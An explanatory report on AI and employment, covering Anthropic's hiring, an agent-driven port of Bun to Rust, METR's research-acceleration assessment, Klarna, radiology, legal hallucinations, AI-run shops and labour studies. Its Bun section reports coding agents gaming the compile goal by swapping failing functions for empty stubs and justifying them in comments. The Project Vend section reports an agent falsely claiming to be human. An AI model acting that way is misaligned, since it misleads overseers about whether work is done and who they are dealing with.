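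Since early 2025, the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all its technical staff from 21% to 14%. Anthropic also tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring grew in absolute terms, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The percentages therefore don't show whether Anthropic hired fewer juniors or just many more senior people. If technical hiring had also tripled, the number of juniors hired would not have changed, because 27% of 100 and 9% of 300 are both 27.

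The managers' answers are more direct evidence of substitution. In an April survey of Anthropic's managers, reported by NDTV, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. They could be wrong about how many they would have hired without AI, but they make the hiring decisions. Administrative hiring also grew little, while AI assistants took over scheduling, email and routine checks. Replacement at Anthropic therefore seems to consist mainly of jobs that the company never created, which makes the people affected hard to count.

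Anthropic's account of how its staff progress suggests why juniors would be affected first. New employees get tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Claude is good at well-specified work but still has large gaps in choosing goals. This gives the company a reason to keep its senior staff, though it will also need a source of future senior staff.

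### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents have also completed a few very large projects with hardly any people. In one, they ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that has over 22 million downloads a month, by rewriting its 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust. In Zig, programmers have to make sure that memory is released exactly once, and mistakes sometimes made Bun leak memory or crash. Rust handles much of this automatically and rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

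Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved all of it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, as the only engineer supervising up to 64 agents at a time. Sumner is Bun's creator and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide for the other agents.
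2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for reasons why the translation was wrong, and another applied their corrections.
3. At this stage none of the new code worked. The compiler, the software that turns code into a program a computer can run, produced about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them in parallel.
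4. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed on all six of the platforms Sumner was testing.

The agents still needed human supervision. Early on, some ran commands that interfered with the others' work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled but didn't do the work, and added long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed such a comment, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He spent most of the 11 days watching for problems like these and correcting the process instead of the code.

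The project suited AI agents because the old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do. Bun also had an unusually good set of tests, with more than a million checks. Its developers had written them in a different language from Bun itself, so the same tests worked on both versions. Thousands of files could be divided among different agents. Sumner merged the code well before releasing it, which left time to fix mistakes. If a reviewing agent was too lenient, the compiler or the tests would usually catch the errors it missed. The AI critic in the Remote Labor Index had no such checks when it judged a bathroom design.

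By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port had introduced and the tests had missed. All have since been fixed. In one case, a line of the old code both carried out an action and checked that it had worked. The Rust version leaves out that kind of check in the copy that users get, so it left out the action too. The action still ran in the version that developers use for testing.

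Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new Bun since June. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed this by inspecting the copy on his computer. Sumner lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes.

At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, so the agents cost $55,000 per engineer-year saved, plus his own time. Few companies could hire such an engineer for that. But he adds that Bun would never have spent a year on the port and would instead have gone on fixing bugs one at a time, so the agents didn't take work away from three engineers. The port does show that one expert with agents can do work that used to require a team, if the work comes with a way to check it. Most software projects start with a customer who isn't sure what to ask for, and have no old program to compare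 the result with.

### Code grew faster than releases

For ordinary software work, the gap between how much code people write and how much of it reaches a finished product matters more. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests (sets of changes submitted for others to review and merge) with AI. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases, the versions that go out to users, by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

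An employer would make very different decisions depending on which of these measures it used. To produce as many pull requests as before, a firm would need about 48% of its programmers' time, since each person produces 2.09 times as many. To produce as many releases as before, it would need about 77%, since each person produces 30% more. Where coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release took more than twice as much activity as before.

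Some of the extra code may be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to more releases, for instance because it makes each release better. Some may also have been written for ideas that turned out badly. When trying an idea takes a day instead of a month, a sensible team tries more ideas, and most of them still fail.

Work other than coding also limits how much code people can usefully produce. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if this other work is a strict bottleneck, a team that spends half its time coding can at most double its code output. Commits at Anthropic have risen fivefold, so either agents now do much of the other work too, or people do less of it for each commit, by reviewing less closely or writing code for less important purposes. If people are doing less of it, commits would be a poor measure of what employers want.

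### Research with AI help

Outsiders can compare one result of an AI company's research over time: how quickly its models improve. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lets readers compare how productive people feel, how much code they write and how fast the research moves.

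| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 times | working without AI |
| Code commits per engineer, May 2026 | 5.1 times | December 2025 |
| Pace of improvement in models, October 2026 | about 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The periods differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern resembles the one in ordinary software. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR considers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR is cautious partly because of its own trials with programmers.

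Even the doubling is uncertain. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The estimate also relies largely on tasks with clear answers, and models may be improving faster at these than at other work. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

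METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

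Whatever the size of the gains, staff told METR that they came mainly from people working with AI rather than from AI working alone. A company that wants to stay ahead has good reason to use this kind of augmentation to do more research rather than to employ fewer researchers. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. It also found no obvious obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it has little confidence in this finding.

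### Research without much help

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company's own figures suggest that the system can do such tasks, but not yet reliably. Even when its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a researcher four to eight hours, people had to step in on more than half of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of that length, so they finished fewer than 18% without help, if both figures apply to the same sort of work. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

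Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two research questions from unpublished papers, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

There are only two studies, and newer models might do better. The original researchers may also have judged the agents harshly, since they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. But few people were better placed to tell whether the agents had answered it, and the failures fit what Anthropic reports about Claude. Models can now often carry out an experiment that someone has specified, but deciding which experiment would settle the question is harder for them. No set of tests will show that an agent has chosen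 the wrong experiment.

Mathematics avoids part of this difficulty, because the questions are already posed and other people can check a proof. Epoch AI assembled 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Two new proofs are valuable despite the 66 failures, but less so if someone has to read 66 convincing but faulty proofs to find them. How much time this saves a mathematician therefore depends on whether a computer can check the proofs.

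## Systems at work in customer service, medicine, law and business

A computer can check some proofs, but it usually takes a person to find mistakes in customer service, radiology, law and shopkeeping, such as a wrongly refused refund or a missed tumour. Employers have used AI in all four fields anyway, with very different results.

### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024. In its first month, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations and did the work of 700 full-time employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. That August, Klarna said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024).

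In May 2025 Klarna partly changed course. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that service quality had suffered, and that the company went back to hiring people. A pilot scheme for remote support staff had only two workers at first, according to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, though Klarna wanted any customer who asked to speak to a person to be able to do so.

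Meanwhile the chatbot kept taking on more work. In late 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). By August 2026 the figure was 1,000 employees, according to Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?*. These are Klarna's own estimates of workload, not counts of jobs lost. Some of the work may also be new, because customers may ask a chatbot things they would never have waited on the phone to ask.

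Klarna's total staff fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. But the company had laid people off and frozen most hiring outside engineering from 2023, before the chatbot existed, so the chatbot can't have caused the whole fall. Female Invest gives a figure of just over 3,400 for August 2026. The two sources may count staff differently, but together they show no sign of another steep fall this year. Klarna (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was 27% higher than a year earlier.

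Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year, he said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026). At that rate, a workforce of 3,000 would shrink to 1,920 in two years if Klarna replaced nobody. Shrinking that much over four years would mean replacing about half of those who leave, so the forecast still allows for considerable hiring.

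Klarna's chatbot does best with routine contacts, such as a customer asking when her next payment is due, which requires looking up a date in the company's records. It struggled with cases that needed judgement, and Klarna has been recruiting people for the complex ones, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. For example, if a customer says her coat never arrived and the shop says it did, somebody has to get evidence from both and decide who bears the loss.

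For this reason, the share of contacts a chatbot handles can greatly overstate the share of work it does. IBTimes UK reports that a chatbot at Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. If those take a person four minutes each and the rest take twelve, the chatbot would do only 23% of the work. Ingka kept around 8,500 jobs it might have cut, and retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers. It could do this because, unlike a company that only answers queries, it had a design business to move them into, with revenue of €1.3 billion in 2024.

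Neither company's figures show how often its chatbot settles a dispute wrongly. Customers who gave up look the same in the records as customers who got what they needed, unless somebody follows up with them.

### Radiology, ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, and radiologists have done well. *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average pay was about $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong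 about the timing but not the direction.

Most AI used in hospitals is specialised. Developers train each system on many images of one kind to answer one question, such as whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer. A regulator then authorises it for that purpose. A general vision-language model accepts any image and any question, but usually lacks a regulator's approval for diagnosis. It also tends to receive less of the scan. A CT scan can have hundreds of slices and thousands of shades of grey, while an ordinary picture file holds one slice in 256 shades.

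On difficult cases, general models were far behind qualified radiologists in 2025. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025), which used 50 such cases, qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% a couple of months later, passing the trainees. On multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays in *ReXVQA* (2025), MedGemma, a Google model adapted for medicine, scored about 84%, compared with 77% for the best of three trainee radiologists. But the listed answers show what to look for, and knowing that is much of a radiologist's skill. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 still did badly on the chest X-ray task in *Agents' Last Exam*. All of these models have stronger successors.

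Specialised systems have much better evidence behind them, because researchers have tried them on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had a mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each one. In the AI group, a specialised system first scored the risk, and only the images with the highest scores went to two readers. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. The full results, published in January 2026, showed that fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers. Cancers discovered between screenings, which are often ones the readers missed, occurred in 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without.

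This did replace skilled work, but only the second reading of a mammogram. At least one radiologist still looked at every image. The same scheme would save no readings in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. The rest of the job includes advising other doctors, talking to patients, supervising scans and teaching. By Amdahl's law, software that read every image instantly would make a radiologist about 1.56 times as productive, so a hospital that then ordered 56% more scans would need as many radiologists as before. Doctors are more willing to order scans when reading them is cheaper and faster.

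Law and insurance keep a radiologist involved even where the software might manage alone. Regulators have authorised most radiology systems as aids to a clinician, so a hospital that removed the clinician would be using them outside their approved purpose. Mousa quotes a malpractice policy that covers only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software report alone would itself have to pay for any harm from a missed tumour, and one lawsuit could cost more than it saved on a radiologist's salary.

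### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers now use AI for research, drafting and contract review, but whoever signs a court filing is responsible for it. The tools are already competitive in average quality. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), from the testing firm Vals AI, compared several tools with lawyers working without AI. When answering questions about documents, the best tool scored 95% and the lawyers 70%. When marking up changes to a contract, the lawyers scored higher, at about 80% against 65%. In a second test in October 2025, on legal research, the AI tools scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vendors could decline to take part, so the results probably overstate the tools' quality somewhat.

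The average doesn't show the error that lawyers most need to avoid, which is citing a case that doesn't exist. A model may do this, while a human researcher who does badly usually overlooks a useful case. Legal research companies reduce the risk by having the software fetch real documents for the model to work from. Their tools still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools tested are now fairly old.

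The chance of at least one error grows with the length of a brief, as it does with the length of a task, so a lawyer has to look up every citation even though nearly all are usually correct.

Many people don't. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer using ChatGPT had relied on fabricated cases, as listed by Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The total has grown quickly since:

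| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first count comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the last from Vaquill (2026), which places 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions in the United States. In both intervals the database grew by about five decisions a day. The steady rate could mean that lawyers are checking more carefully while more of them use AI, or that Charlotin and the courts can only handle a limited number of cases. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written research, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

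Only 15 of the 43 decisions that Charlotin listed in early May for the preceding two weeks involved lawyers, while 25 involved people representing themselves. Two of those lawyers had used CoCounsel and Lexis+, which are products for lawyers, and courts made both pay. Officials also cite invented cases. In a murder case, Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order, which contained invented cases too. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award for the same reason.

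Checking citations may come to take less work. Charlotin has built software that looks for invented references, and a computer can easily confirm that a case exists. Confirming that the case supports the argument is harder, and his database has a separate category for misrepresentations of real cases. A new court rule quoted by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate.

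The tests and sanctions don't show whether law firms employ fewer people. A firm could use AI for most of its research and cut junior posts, and courts would have no reason to notice if a partner checked and signed everything.

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business requires many kinds of work at once, and the results are easy to measure in money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 test in which the company and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

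The second phase went better. By December, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and the business had machines in three cities, according to Anthropic's follow-up post, *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but it had also made many other changes. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices with a web browser. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow a procedure, so that it looked up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

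A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper agent and had many of the same weaknesses.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions changed at the same time and employees had grown bored with tricking the agents. People also still stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were keener to trick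 the agent than the employees were, got it to give stock away and left its business over $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to real shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on Claude. Luna orders stock, sets prices and schedules the human staff. The founders wanted to learn where such agents fail rather than build a chain of shops.

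After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. The shop had taken in around $20,000 and spent about the same on the AI alone, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The true loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget, which was less than $40,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and the takings roughly cancel out the AI bill, so the loss would be about $37,500 before wages and stock. Andon Labs must therefore be covering some of the costs separately.

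Luna's mistakes were mostly in commercial judgement and memory. It priced a book at $48 that normally sells for $25. Andon Labs had to step in several times over employment law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but felt that he was almost running the shop himself, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because that would have left nobody watching the front.

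Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a similar start. Its agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor tables, all fairly well-defined jobs. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes for a menu that didn't use them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café took $5,700 in about four weeks and spent over $16,000, some of it on setting up. Andon Labs said the agent repeated orders because old ones had dropped out of the limited text the model could take into account.

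A newer model from OpenAI did not make the café profitable. In the summer Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were going to waste. Waste was then close to zero. But by November the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and lunchtime customers were walking out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). The café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and the AI often costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

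These experiments have no comparison group, so the losses don't prove that a person would have done better with the same budget. Many people lose money on shops selling candles and board games, and an agent that took over a busy bakery might have kept it going. But any competent café owner would have noticed that customers wanted food.

### Do rules and liability only delay replacement?

Cost is not the main barrier in any of these four cases. Luna's AI bill was about $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a full-time manager would cost in San Francisco. It looks high only because the shop sells so little. Limited ability, rather than the law, kept Luna and Mona from making a profit. In particular, they were poor at noticing over several months that a plan wasn't working.

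Klarna's difficulty is partly ability too, since its chatbot did badly on the contacts that needed judgement. In law, the tools are able enough, but not reliable enough for a lawyer to file their work unread. Poor reliability can also make AI unusable for much simpler tasks. Starbucks dropped an AI system for counting stock after nine months, following reports that it miscounted and slowed down the baristas (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). Responsibility matters most in radiology, where the many parts of the job that don't involve images are also an obstacle.

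A common reply is that barriers such as licences and liability will only delay replacement. Legislators can change the rules, and insurers can price the risk once they have enough data. This has begun to happen in radiology, where European regulations in 2022 allowed a system called ChestLink to report some chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Vendors could also accept liability themselves if their systems were good enough, which would remove hospitals' main reason for caution.

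Institutions can cut jobs without changing any rule, because a law that requires a signature doesn't specify how many people they must employ to sign. If each radiologist approved twice as many reports, a hospital would need half as many radiologists for the same number of scans and would still comply with the law.

The reply is right about the direction, but the barriers are less arbitrary than it suggests. Insurers exclude unsupervised diagnoses partly because nobody yet knows how often the software will be wrong in an ordinary hospital, and finding out takes large, slow trials like MASAI. The lawyers in Charlotin's database also show the danger of keeping a person only to sign off the software's work. A radiologist given half as long for each scan is still accountable for missed tumours but is more likely to miss them. Delay also matters in itself, since a radiologist who qualified in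 2016, against Hinton's advice, has already had ten years of rising pay.

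## Employment, hiring and company data

Economists use records covering thousands of employers to find out whether employers in general are replacing people with AI. Payroll records count the people firms pay, often by age and occupation, but usually cover only the clients of one payroll company. Job postings appear quickly and describe the work in detail, but a firm can advertise a job and never fill it. Household surveys such as the US Current Population Survey represent the whole country and include people without jobs, but they reach too few people to track small groups, such as accountants in their early twenties.

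None of these sources records why a job disappeared, and replacement can begin without affecting the totals. Suppose one of the building merchant's five clerks leaves for another job, and the merchant has an AI agent process her invoices instead of hiring someone new. Nobody is laid off and no job is advertised. If the merchant spends the money on a delivery driver, its total employment doesn't change either. If higher interest rates slow building work in the same month, an economist looking at the payroll can't tell whether the clerk's job went unfilled because of the agent or the interest rates.

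### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that replacement has begun concerns early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ over 26 million US workers. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure score, then follow employment by age in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

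Between 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. The number in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This 19% is the study's headline figure, and it is easy to mistake for the share of jobs lost. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Older workers have no comparable gap.

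The gap comes from slower hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, but employers are hiring fewer new young workers. Everyone in this age group turns 26 within four years, so a firm can shrink the group quickly without dismissing anyone. The gap could also reflect the general slowdown in US hiring, because many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and depend heavily on new openings. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

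A fall of this size hardly affects total employment. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) describes a similar ADP sample in which people aged 22 to 25 were 7.4% of the workforce. About 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the 11% fall applies to only about 4% of all workers. That is a loss of less than half a percent of total employment over three and a half years, while employment in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample grew by about 6%.

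Usage data give some reason to suspect that AI is the cause. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). Collaborative use was not associated with slower growth. The headline gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

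But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The table shows the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, before and after adjusting for some of those differences.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
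| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. It's unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If degrees mainly indicate the kind of written-down knowledge that models are good at, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if graduates' jobs suffered for some other reason, such as the disruption of schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

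The exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. They have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since peaking in mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, so these occupations are now 17 points below their pre-pandemic position.

The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is compatible with no gap. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at new or small firms, which the ADP sample mostly leaves out. The fall in young people's white-collar employment therefore looks real, but the 19% figure can't be applied to the whole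 country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

### The case for remote work

The most developed rival explanation is that firms hire fewer beginners because so many people now work from home. Beginners need supervision, which is harder to give remotely, and they learn partly by sitting near colleagues. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation with 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

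One study found that AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. When 683 occupations were ranked by exposure to each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom. A study of AI alone may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

Taken separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI predict about the same decline in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, that share had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

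Such a result depends on the relatively few occupations that rank high on one measure and low on the other. It could also mislead if one measure is less accurate, because the analysis may then attribute the effects of both to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler measure remote work by what job advertisements offered in 2021 and 2022, and AI exposure by a language model's judgement of what AI could speed up. They simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result.

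Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, but found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by job titles and work histories, mostly from online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. In the payroll data, even among jobs classified as impossible to do from home, young people's employment has grown more slowly where AI exposure is higher, which remote work can't easily explain. The highly exposed jobs in this group include bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks.

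The timing suggests that AI did not cause the first part of the decline. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall relative to other hiring in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler date the break to late 2022, so the argument depends partly on how one reads the same graph. But even in September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI, according to Employ America.

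The timing of the later decline is harder to explain by remote work. Most of the shift to working from home had happened by 2022, while the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, though firms may be slow to change how they hire. Remote work could also have made junior jobs easier to automate. If a junior analyst gets written instructions and returns a file, an AI agent can take over the job with little reorganisation. Deming suggests that the pandemic made much junior office work like this.

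### No spike among new graduates

The unemployment rate in June was 5.7% for people aged 22 to 27 with a degree and 4.1% for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Unemployment among young graduates has risen, as one might expect if employers were turning away large numbers of beginners. However, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis found that remote work explained the rise and AI did not, according to the part of the same radio report carried by OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

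*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the summer of 2026 because it might be the first in which enough employers used AI for an effect to be visible. It compares June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Their average summer unemployment rate has been between 6.3% and 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

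Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike in 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who want a job but have stopped looking, which raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, and still found no significant increase. Like Lambert and Schindler, they found some sign of a link with remote work.

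This result is compatible with the 19% gap, because someone who can't get an exposed job isn't necessarily unemployed. A graduate who hoped to be a data analyst and now works as a care assistant counts as employed, and one who stays at university for another degree isn't counted as unemployed because they aren't looking for work. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, since growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. AI may therefore be moving graduates into worse jobs instead of making them unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result counts strongly against the idea that AI has already put a large share of graduates out of work.

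The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so a weaker economy is a simpler explanation than AI for the rise in both groups.

### Agents and share prices

Most of these studies rely on exposure scores based on what a chatbot could do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) looks at agents instead, and infers each company's exposure from the stock market. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. When a model's response ends with a request to use a tool, such as running code, the paper counts the response's tokens as agent use. The agents' share of all tokens rose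 from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

For each listed company, the calculation fits this equation to about 26 weeks of data:

*r* = *a* + *bF* + *cm* + error

where *r* is the return on the company's shares that week, *F* is the growth in agent use and *m* is the return on the whole stock market. The number *b* is the company's "agentic beta". It is high if the shares tend to do better than the market would predict in weeks when agent use grows quickly. The reasoning is that investors know a good deal about which companies agents will affect, and that prices combine what they know.

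Borri and colleagues then matched 1,784 companies to 34.8 million job postings. Companies whose beta was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine months. For a firm with 1,000 employees that normally advertises 100 jobs in six months, a difference of 2.11% is about two postings, or 0.2% of its workforce.

The decline was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs. In a separate test, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's beta at its value just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much-improved coding agent, on 29 September 2025. Over the next six months, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job postings overall and 4.54% lower growth in non-senior postings. The estimate for senior jobs could be due to chance. Advertised wages did not fall.

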